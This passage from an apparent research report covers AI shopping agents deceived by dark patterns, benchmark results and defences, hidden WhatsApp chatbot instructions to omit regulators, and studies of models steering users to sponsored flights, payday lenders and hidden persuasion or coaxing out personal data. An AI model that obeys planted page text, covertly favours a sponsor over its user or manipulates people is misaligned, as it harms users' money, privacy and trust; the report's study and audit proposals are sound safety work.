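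The placement of the tricks can't explain the gap between DECEPTICON's and SusBench's results, because both put each trick where the task required the agent to pass. The kind of trick probably matters more. In SusBench, agents and people ignored fake signs of popularity 93% of the time. In DECEPTICON, they worked on most agents about 90% of the time, but on only 18% of people. One of SusBench's examples used invented popularity to promote a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, which an agent can easily decline. But if the user asks for "the best" product, a claim that everyone buys it looks like relevant evidence.

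Findings are more consistent on which deceptive designs work on both people and agents. In SusBench, people and agents combined avoided hidden information only 11% of the time and preselected options 29% of the time. Tang and colleagues also found that both groups were poor at avoiding these two designs but good at resisting urgency and shaming.

Guo and colleagues left out nagging. They also left out "friend spam", in which a service uses someone's contact list to recruit their friends, because its effects are hard to test in isolation. This omission matters because an agent with access to the user's contacts could invite 150 people to join a booking service while trying to reserve a table.

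### Why agents go along

Agents that are good at finishing tasks are good at getting past obstacles, and the quickest way past a pop-up is often to accept it. Ersoy and colleagues found that the two agents most vulnerable to deceptive designs, Skyvern and BrowserUse, were also among the best at completing tasks. Weaker agents often avoided deceptive designs by accident. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which an agent avoided the deception but failed the task, and in most of them the agent got stuck or stopped before the deception could work.

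Agents may also notice a trick without treating it as a problem. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both wrote in their reasoning that a box for sharing personal data was already ticked, but left it ticked. Claude also noticed an extra item in the shopping cart but went on to the checkout. Correcting the order would have added a step without bringing the purchase the user had asked for any closer. When people did the same task, 70% noticed the extra item and corrected the order.

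On a deceptive interface, an agent can reach the wrong outcome even when every click fits the task. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, give the example of a shop that adds a warranty to the cart. The user wants the agent to click "checkout", but that click now buys the warranty too. A safety check that tests only whether the click fits the task would allow it.

An agent is more likely to fall for at least one trick when a site uses several. Yang and colleagues reran TrickyArena with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from 2026, and found that single tricks worked 29.5% of the time. In runs with several tricks, at least one worked 54.4% of the time. This is about what would be expected if the tricks worked independently at the single-trick rate, since at least one would then succeed 50% of the time with two tricks (1 − 0.705²) and 65% with three. Tricks occasionally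 reinforce each other. Ersoy and colleagues describe an agent that ignored a political donation advert when it appeared alone but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups also got in its way.

### Do more capable models do better?

The older evidence suggests that deceptive interfaces fool larger models, and models that reason more, more often. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of the same Qwen model and found that deceptive designs worked on 39% of tasks with the smallest model and 74% with the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 38% to 71%. In one task, the agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy model B before stocks ran out. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer, but with more reasoning it closed the pop-up and later treated it as evidence that model B was worth buying.

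Shi and colleagues tested slightly newer models in late 2025 and found uneven progress. GPT-5.1 ignored every ordinary pop-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on 62% of the ordinary pop-ups and on all of those that another model had tailored to the user's goal. When the shop quietly added items to the cart or inflated the total, all five agents missed the change every time they reached the checkout, despite a mild warning that websites might be untrustworthy.

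Detailed safety rules reduced the share of cart items that the agents missed to between 11% and 27%, but the agents still missed at least 75% of the inflated totals. GPT-5.1 noticed none of the totals that were 20% too high. An agent that missed such an error would pay 144 euros for the 120-euro dinner. A payment mandate with a limit of 125 euros would block this payment, but it wouldn't block a service charge of one euro per guest.

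*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 in nine imitation marketplaces, where each task had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the user's requirements. In one version, the marketplace promoted other products through eight techniques, including sponsored placement, discount labels and charges that appeared late. All the prices and product details were true, and the agent could find them before paying. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the techniques and 17.3% with them.

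Here the more capable models did better. On the general shopping site, with all eight techniques on and the models set to reason briefly, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90%. But in a shop with 2,112 products, even with more reasoning, Sol's rate fell from 90% without the techniques to zero with them. In all 50 attempts with the techniques on, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results.

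These findings are compatible if greater capability first exposes an agent to more tricks and only later helps it resist them. A weak model gets lost before the checkout, a better one reaches it and accepts the warranty, and a stronger one may remove the warranty. This explanation is still a guess, but running the newest models on DECEPTICON's tasks would test it.

### Which defences helped

Warning agents about dark patterns gives them only limited protection. In DECEPTICON, giving agents definitions and examples of dark patterns reduced the tricks' success by 12% on average. Using a second model to point out the suspicious part of each page reduced it by 29%. When Ersoy and colleagues gave agents step-by-step instructions for avoiding one trick, the trick still worked 43% of the time.

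Two defences from 2026 instead make the agent check its work at fixed points. Veer, by Yang and colleagues, predicts the result of a click. If that result includes something the user didn't request, such as the warranty, Veer removes it, checks that it is gone and lets the agent continue. Li and colleagues have the agent write down the user's requirements before it starts browsing. Before buying, the agent can use a tool to check whether it has searched widely enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice.

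The table shows how often runs went wrong, which means that a trick worked in TrickyArena or that the agent didn't buy the best product in CAVEAT:

| Test and model | No defence | Written advice only | Structured checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena with one trick, GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.5% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| TrickyArena with several tricks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.4% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| CAVEAT's shopping site, GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.3% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
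| CAVEAT's shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.7% | 20.0% |

On CAVEAT's ordinary shopping site, the agent took 2.6 times as long with the checks as without them. That delay seems reasonable when buying a laptop, but perhaps not when buying a coffee. Each team also tested its own defence against tricks it already knew about, so a shop that adapted to the checks might deceive agents more often than in these tests.

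### What a supervisor sees

Tang and colleagues also tested whether having a person watch the agent helps. They asked 22 people to do eight of the tasks alone and to supervise Operator, the most cautious agent in their first experiment, on the other eight. The participants didn't know the study was about dark patterns. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator and could let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what it did.

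Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the tricks 72% of the time on average when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised an agent. Tang and colleagues write that the supervised agent did better in 14 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. With only about 11 people per task in each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

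Supervisors did worst on the five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask the user during the first experiment, including one with a preselected data-sharing option and one that pushed the user to register an account. They avoided the trick in these tasks only 54% of the time on average. In the account task, they avoided it 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone. Some participants considered registration normal, so they had no reason to object. An agent that pauses at the right moment still depends on the user to recognise the problem, as approval prompts do.

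Participants also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when they watched the agent than when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Participants often avoided a trick simply because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

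Better displays may not be enough to help people oversee agents reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

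Most users of a commercial agent will see less than these participants did. Someone who asks an agent to book a table and then puts the phone away sees only the restaurant, the date and the total. If the total includes a donation preselected on the booking page, the user has no reason to refuse the payment unless they know what the dinner should have cost.

### When one company runs the agent and designs the page

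In all these experiments, the agent was working on somebody else's website. A company that runs a platform agent, such as Tencent or Alipay, can do more about dark patterns than any of the defences above, even though outside businesses design many of the pages on its platform.

WeChat could spare its users most deceptive interfaces. When Xiaowei calls a restaurant's functions in development mode, it doesn't need to go through pages with countdown timers and pop-ups. WeChat could require every business to supply the full price at the start and leave optional extras unselected. It could also keep paid placements out of the comparison. CAVEAT suggests that excluding them would help a lot, since the same agents usually found the best product once the marketplace stopped promoting others.

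The company could also let the agent encounter these tricks without the user seeing them. In automatic mode, Xiaowei operates a mini-program's pages directly, so it may meet the same pre-ticked boxes as a person would. A business could do the same thing with functions by making "add cancellation insurance" a setting that is on unless the agent changes it. A person using the page would have a chance to spot the box, while someone using the agent might see only a slightly higher total.

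None of these experiments tested either outcome. CAVEAT comes closest because its marketplaces have their own interests, but its agents don't belong to the marketplaces. For a direct test, researchers could give a platform's agent and a group of people the same shopping requests in the same app, then compare the prices, extras and alternatives each saw. To find out whether paid placement caused a difference, they would also need to repeat the requests without it, and only the platform can switch it off.

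## When the agent serves the platform: hidden instructions and personalised persuasion

A shop can mislead an agent only through its own pages, but the company that runs the agent can give it instructions directly, and users rarely see them. On 19 October 2026, *WIRED* reported that some instructions for the AI chatbot that answers people who contact WhatsApp Support had leaked from Meta's WhatsApp.

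### Instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, found the instructions on 8 October in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages, where browsers didn't display them. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), by Redact's founder, reproduces two of them.

The first was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp lets people do this only in the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone has to wait for WhatsApp to remove the account. It generally does so after 120 days without use, or 365 days in the US. The hidden text repeated these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." WhatsApp also told the chatbot not to suggest that the company could delete the account manually, or that the user could try another phone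 with an active number.

The second applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. It told the chatbot not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user had brought them up. Yet WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe says users may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out.

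Redact counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the 545 help pages it read. Most were routine, and a few, such as an instruction never to suggest entering a false age, protected users. Redact also checked 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages and found no hidden blocks, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*.

Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions, because Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's answers. WhatsApp told *WIRED* that a bug had made the text appear on the pages and that it had fixed the bug. By 18 October all 102 blocks were gone. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

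This explanation fits the second instruction fairly well, since a support chatbot that discusses lawsuits could mislead the user and create legal trouble for the company. It fits the first much less well, because that instruction applied to anyone who had lost their phone, whether or not they mentioned the law. Cornelißen also argues that telling someone which regulator is responsible isn't legal advice.

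The bug concerned where the text appeared, so users can't tell from the fix whether WhatsApp still gives the chatbot the same instructions elsewhere. Redact also found that WhatsApp's servers had sent the hidden blocks to Google's and Bing's crawlers. Another company's assistant could therefore have read them and mistaken them for its own instructions, an accidental prompt injection.

The case is limited evidence about personal agents, because the chatbot's job was to answer support questions and nothing connects the instructions to Muse. But it shows that a platform can instruct an AI to leave something out, and that the user could not tell from the answer. A person who reads that WhatsApp will delete the account after 120 days has received correct information without being told about the regulator.

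### What a platform can earn from an agent

If the chatbot obeyed, WhatsApp may have received fewer complaints, but it didn't sell anything. The operator of a personal agent can profit more directly from the agent's advice.

Google put ads in the AI-written summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, OpenAI's ads were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Advertisers pay the platform for attention, so the platform gains when the agent mentions an advertiser's restaurant instead of another.

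Commission on purchases creates a different incentive. Meta is exploring ways to earn money from what people buy through Muse but hasn't settled on one. A platform that took 10% of every booking would earn 12 euros from the 120-euro dinner for five, but 20 euros if the agent picked a restaurant where the bill came to 200. A flat fee per booking would remove the reason to prefer the expensive restaurant, but the platform would still prefer restaurants that paid the fee.

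A platform that earns its money from advertising also benefits when people stay in its app. An agent that books a table in one minute leaves less time for ads, so the company might be tempted to have it ask more questions or suggest a video while the user waits. There is less evidence about this than about sponsored products.

By contrast, subscriptions give Meta a good reason to make Muse efficient, because people who pay for it can cancel if it wastes their time. But they won't cancel over bad advice they don't notice.

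### Do models favour a sponsor when asked?

Companies can act on these incentives only if their models follow their instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models. Each played a booking assistant for a travel site with a few sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model was given two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. The site's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it.

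Most of the models (18 of the 23, according to a summary by the marketing blog Goodie) recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 28% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53%. These percentages are rough because they depend on which AI model judged what each reply recommended. With different judges, the downloadable models' figure ranged from 47% to 71% for the same replies.

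The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. Even at the lowest figure, a traveller who always followed the advice would overpay by an average of about $352 per trip (0.469 × $750).

The models also often failed to disclose clearly that a flight was sponsored. In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored flight anyway in 79 of 100 trials, and clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those. The ten downloadable models brought it up less often, in 42% of trials, but were no better at disclosing the sponsorship.

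In the most worrying test, the user was in financial distress and the models had instructions to promote three payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. All 200 replies from OpenAI's two models counted as promotion, as did 958 of 1,000 from the other models. However, the researchers counted any reply that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against one. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this had inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few for such a precise estimate, but the true rate was almost certainly very high.

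Most of these twelve models are small or old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may comply less often. When students asked for help with a maths problem, GPT-4o promoted paid study tools in 4 of 100 trials, compared with 58 for GPT-3.5.

### Asking for a table

Users in the flight experiment had a simple defence. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the request, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The ten downloadable models then recommended the sponsored flight in only 1% of trials, and OpenAI's two never did. When the travel site instead instructed GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, the share of trials in which it recommended the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%.

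The table itself may have had little effect. Another version of the request simply asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and it reduced the ten models' rate to 2.4%. Both versions gave the model a clear rule that left no room for favouring the sponsor. Such a rule is harder to write for a restaurant, where the user also cares about the food, the noise and whether Maria can eat there.

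The defence also worked because the model could see both flights. If a platform removes the cheaper restaurants from a list before its agent sees it, even a neutral comparison will leave them out.

### Do people notice?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well sponsored advice works on people. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

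Afterwards, participants could report whether they had noticed any bias and name the books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were right, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing:

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
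| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference on its own, but there was a large increase when the researchers instructed it to persuade. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still worked on many people, and only 14.6% of them reported noticing any bias.

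The labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. The chatbot kept arguing for the sponsored books in much the same way, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Much of that argument consisted of making the other books look worse. The chatbots added warnings to their descriptions of these books, or described them briefly and flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this more. That is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, but it helps explain why a label on the sponsored book didn't protect people. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) makes the related point that disclosure rules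 assume there is a recognisable advertisement to label. A commercial instruction can also affect how an assistant describes competing products.

People also can't count on worse answers to reveal the promotion. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of ads inside chatbot replies, found that instructing models to insert ads lowered the models' scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

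Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But when participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, a drop equal to roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep their book.

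The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary shopping in one respect, because the book was free and the researchers asked participants not to look up more information about it elsewhere. Someone about to spend 200 euros has more reason to check. The experiment may also understate the effect, because a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them instead of choosing books at random.

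The five models didn't differ reliably in how well they persuaded, although models had differed greatly in the flight experiment. The difference in instructions probably explains this. A model that is only encouraged to favour sponsors can still put the user first, as Claude Opus 4.5 usually did, but a model explicitly told to persuade has less choice. A careful model therefore gives users little protection from an operator who is determined to use it for selling.

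### How much does personal data add?

The chatbots in the book experiment had only the information people gave them in one conversation. An agent with access to years of messages and payments has far more, but the evidence is mixed on whether this would make its arguments more convincing.

The best-known evidence in favour is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 900 people in short online debates. Each debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. Maier and colleagues describe this as out-persuading humans by a factor of about 1.8, which is easy to misread. In debates where one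 side was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 with personal details 64.4% of the time, and 64.4 ÷ 35.6 is about 1.8.

Much larger experiments, however, found that personalisation adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalised arguments shifted opinions by less than one percentage point more than arguments that were the same for everyone. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

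The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with a human who had no personal details, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of debating an AI. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without personal details, in a sample about 85 times as large, so their study gives a better estimate of what those details add to a political argument.

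It may not apply to shopping, though. Someone's age and party are a poor guide to which argument about taxes will persuade them, but a record of what they ate, what they paid and who they went with is probably a much better guide to which restaurant they can be talked into. In the book experiment, the chatbots often tied sponsored books to tastes that people had mentioned. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this, though this is again only a correlation.

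*Human Decision-making Is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions closer to those a personal agent would influence. Its 233 participants discussed financial choices, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Some talked to a neutral assistant and others to one with a hidden aim of pushing them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of people with the manipulative assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8% of those with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%.

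A third assistant, given a list of psychological tactics, did no better than the one that had only a hidden aim. The sample was small, and participants discussed set scenarios rather than their own money and friends. The study shows the effect of a hidden aim but does not isolate the effect of personal data.

Personal data had a much clearer effect on which product a model chose to push. Maier and colleagues varied how much money the traveller had and how much commission the travel site earned, then recorded how often GPT-3.5 recommended the expensive flight:

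| Commission for the site | Traveller has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The model's recommendations depended heavily on the traveller's wealth and hardly at all on the commission. The richer traveller got no more for the extra $750 than the poorer one would have, though one could defend the model for sparing people who couldn't afford the higher fare. An agent that can see a user's bank balance could steer wealthier users towards more expensive options in every purchase. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which Wu and colleagues also found in a milder form across their models. Those models recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time.

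A platform could therefore use personal data to choose which users hear an argument, even if the argument is the same for all of them. Studies that only compare personalised arguments with general ones would not detect this.

### Chatbots that ask for more

A platform that lacks a piece of personal data can have its agent ask for it. In a randomised trial with 502 people, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested chatbots that tried to draw out such details. They combined three models with four sets of instructions, which gave twelve chatbots with about 42 people each:

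- An ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- A direct one openly asked for personal information in every reply.
- A helpful one first answered the user's question and then asked for something in return.
- A sympathetic one also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The three chatbots that asked for personal details got significantly more than the ordinary one. The sympathetic chatbot collected the most, although the researchers had expected the helpful one to do so, since people often trade privacy for a useful service. People considered the sympathetic chatbot about as safe as the ordinary one in many respects, so their sense of risk gave them little warning. Larger models seemed to collect more without making people more suspicious.

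The models were from 2024 or earlier and would refuse a plain request to collect personal data, so the researchers had them play a role such as a detective. A company that trains its own model may not need this workaround. The participants were also talking to an unfamiliar chatbot for a paid study, and may have been more or less open than with an assistant they use every day.

A platform agent needs to ask for less because it can already read the user's messages, but people don't write everything down. An agent that sees an unusually large payment to a clinic might kindly ask whether everything is all right, and the answer would help it both comfort the user and sell them insurance. Some data reaches the platform without the agent asking. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) describes a change to the Irish privacy policy in March 2026,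 after which the built-in chatbot also sends usage and troubleshooting information to Meta. Such data is commonly used to fix faults, but people who ask a chatbot for help may not expect to be supplying it.

### What an integrated agent could do that a stranger can't

Nearly all these experiments tested one conversation with an unfamiliar AI. An agent built into a messaging and payment app could also influence its user in ways these studies didn't test.

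The agent could choose when to persuade the user. In the experiments, the researchers decided when people would shop. An agent that sees the user's salary arrive on the 28th could suggest the dinner for five that evening, at a more expensive restaurant than usual, and the suggestion might look like a thoughtful reminder to see friends. The agent could also use the same information to help the user, for example by pointing out that the rent is due on the 30th.

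The chatbots in the book experiment mentioned a book's popularity much more often for sponsored books than for the others. An agent with access to a user's messages could cite a friend instead. "Maria loved this place" would probably carry more weight than the approval of thousands of strangers. The statement could be true and still mislead, if the agent found it in an old chat and left out two other friends who had complained about the service. Maria would not know that her words were being used in an advertisement.

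An agent may not need to persuade anyone. If a user asks it to book a table and pay within a limit, it can pick the sponsored restaurant itself. In the book experiment, 39% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot still chose a book without a sponsor, but a user who has delegated the choice doesn't get that chance. The flight experiment is the better guide to this risk, because it measured what the models recommended before any person had a say. The more users delegate, the more it matters whose instructions an agent follows, rather than how persuasive it is.

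A long relationship could also make steering harder, because the user might compare prices now and then or hear from a friend that the restaurant was overpriced. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated contact could build either trust or scepticism, and their participants' reaction to learning about the sponsorship suggests that a company caught steering could lose a lot of trust. As with Xiaowei, though, that risk is a weak deterrent to steering that few users would discover.

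### How to detect steering

One suspicious recommendation proves very little, because language models give different answers to the same question and prices change from hour to hour. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that it isn't clear how regulators could check compliance when answers differ between users and sessions. Testers can get around this by asking many times and varying one thing at a time.

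In a paired-account test, a researcher would create two accounts that differ in one respect. For example, one might show a salary payment that morning and the other not. The researcher would request the same dinner through both accounts at the same moment, repeat this with fresh pairs, and compare the restaurants and prices.

How many repetitions this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an agent without any promotion picks a sponsored option 22.4% of the time, like the people who used the search page. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many requests:

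| Sponsored options in the second group | Requests per group |
|---|---|
| 61.2%, as with open persuasion | 22 |
| 40.7%, as with hidden persuasion | 98 |
| 26.8%, as when sponsored books merely came first | 1,500 |

An outsider could therefore detect strong steering within days, but would need thousands of requests to detect a slight bias. Even a slight bias could be worth a lot to a platform that handles millions of orders a day.

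Realistic test accounts are also hard to make. They need friends, old chats and a payment history, and a platform that checks identities may not allow them. Auditors of ordinary chatbots often use the API instead, the interface through which developers send requests to a model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examines whether that is good enough by comparing answers to 117 real shopping questions in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps with those from the companies' APIs. An API would be even less useful for testing an agent like Xiaowei, because the model wouldn't have access to the user's chats and wallet.

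Comparing paired accounts also fails if the agent favours the same partner for everybody, because both accounts get the same restaurant. Detecting this steering requires a log of the options the agent rejected, with the price of each, any payment the platform would have received, and the personal data the agent had read before choosing. An auditor could then pick out cases in which two restaurants met the user's wishes equally well at the same price, but only one paid commission. Without steering, the agent should choose the one that paid about half the time. If it did so in 130 of 200 such cases, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since random variation would usually keep the number between 86 and 114.

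The software around the model should write this log, not the model, as with a record of what Muse has read. The user and a trusted auditor should be able to read the log, but the restaurants should not.

The log should also include the operator's instructions, because a list of rejected restaurants wouldn't reveal an order never to mention a regulator. But the instructions show only what the operator wanted. To learn how they change the agent's behaviour, someone has to run the agent with and without them, and the operator can do that more easily than anyone else. Meta, for example, could ask WhatsApp's support chatbot a hundred times how to delete an account after losing a phone, first with the hidden text and then without it, and count how often the answer mentions a data protection authority.

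## What European, Chinese and American rules require

A platform has little reason to publish such tests or logs unless a law requires it. Most laws that apply to personal agents predate them. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) points out that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Maria a birthday present for up to 50 euros and have it sent to her. The agent searches the chats and finds her message about chemotherapy and strong smells. It picks a set of unscented creams for 45 euros, pays, and gives the shop Maria's name and address. These are the main rules that could apply:

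| Rule | What it secures | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | A legal ground for every use of personal data | National data protection authorities | 4% of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA), EU | A choice before the largest platforms combine data across services | European Commission | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences |
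| Second Payment Services Directive, EU | Proof that the account holder agreed to a payment | National financial supervisors | Varies by country |
| AI Act, EU | Protection from manipulation that causes significant harm | Mainly national authorities | 7% of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Digital Fairness Act, EU (proposed) | Control over contracts an agent concludes, and a ban on dark patterns | National authorities and the Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
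| Personal Information Protection Law, China | Consent, with separate consent for sensitive data | Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, US | Informed consent to subscriptions | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states | Depends on the number of violations |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act, US | Refunds of unauthorised transfers | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators; customers can also sue | Varies |

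### Reading Maria's messages

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR also lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data to carry out a contract with the user, as when the user directly asks an agent to buy a present.

But users usually grant an agent access before they know what they will ask it to do. "Help me with daily tasks" is hardly a specific purpose, while a new consent screen for every task would add to the prompts that people approve without reading. A reasonable compromise would be to treat each request as consent only to the access it requires. Someone who asks the agent to find a present for Maria would be agreeing to a search of their chats with Maria, but not of their other chats.

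Maria's case is harder. The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so it doesn't cover the user. According to its preamble, though, it does apply to companies that provide the means for such activities. For a harmless fact, such as Maria's favourite colour, the company could rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground, provided Maria's own interests don't outweigh them. For health data, the company must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, the most obvious being Maria's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly, so her remark about smells may need the same protection as her diagnosis.

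A strict reading would rule out almost any cloud-based agent that searches private chats, because friends often write about their health. Regulators probably won't go that far, since email services have stored and searched such messages for decades without asking every correspondent for permission. A company can also argue that it only handles the messages on the user's behalf. That argument is plausible while the agent is looking for a present, but much less so if the company uses Maria's message to train a model or sell advertising.

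Maria can ask the company for a copy of her data, object to its use or request deletion, but she first has to know about the agent. A company normally has to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, but it may skip this where the effort would be disproportionate, and a company with millions of users would surely claim that exception.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has no equivalent of legitimate interests, so companies there depend more on consent. They need separate consent to use sensitive information, including data on health, financial accounts and a person's movements. The person must agree to that particular use, and the company can't bundle this consent into its general terms. The company must also explain why it needs the data and how the use could affect the person. As in Europe, the law exempts individuals who handle data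 for personal or family matters, but not companies. On a strict reading, Tencent would therefore need Maria's separate consent before Xiaowei used her message about chemotherapy. Asking her would be difficult, because a request that mentioned the birthday present would spoil the surprise.

US federal law protects Maria least. The US has no general federal privacy law, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets a messaging provider disclose a message if either the sender or the recipient consents. Under that law, the user's consent is enough even if Maria objects. Some states are stricter. California generally requires everyone's consent before a third party may intercept a confidential conversation. The FTC can also act if a company breaks its privacy promises, but those promises usually concern the company's customers, and Maria may not be one.

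### Carrying what the agent learned into another service

The DMA applies to a few very large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Meta but not Tencent. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services, or reuse the data in a service it provides separately, unless it offers the user a specific choice and the user consents. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. This limit on repeated requests is unusual and would be useful for agents in general.

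In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for breaking this rule. From March to November 2024, people in the EU who used Facebook and Instagram had to either let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee. The Commission found that Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less of their data, but Meta rejected the finding.

Meta launched Muse only in the United States. If it brought Muse to Europe and wanted to use people's WhatsApp chats, the 2025 decision suggests it would have to offer a proper alternative to those who refused. That version wouldn't be quite as good, since an agent without access to the chats has less information about Maria's tastes. The DMA's preamble allows a loss of quality if it follows directly from the missing data. Meta could therefore offer worse gift suggestions to people who refused, but it couldn't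 stop them from paying through Muse.

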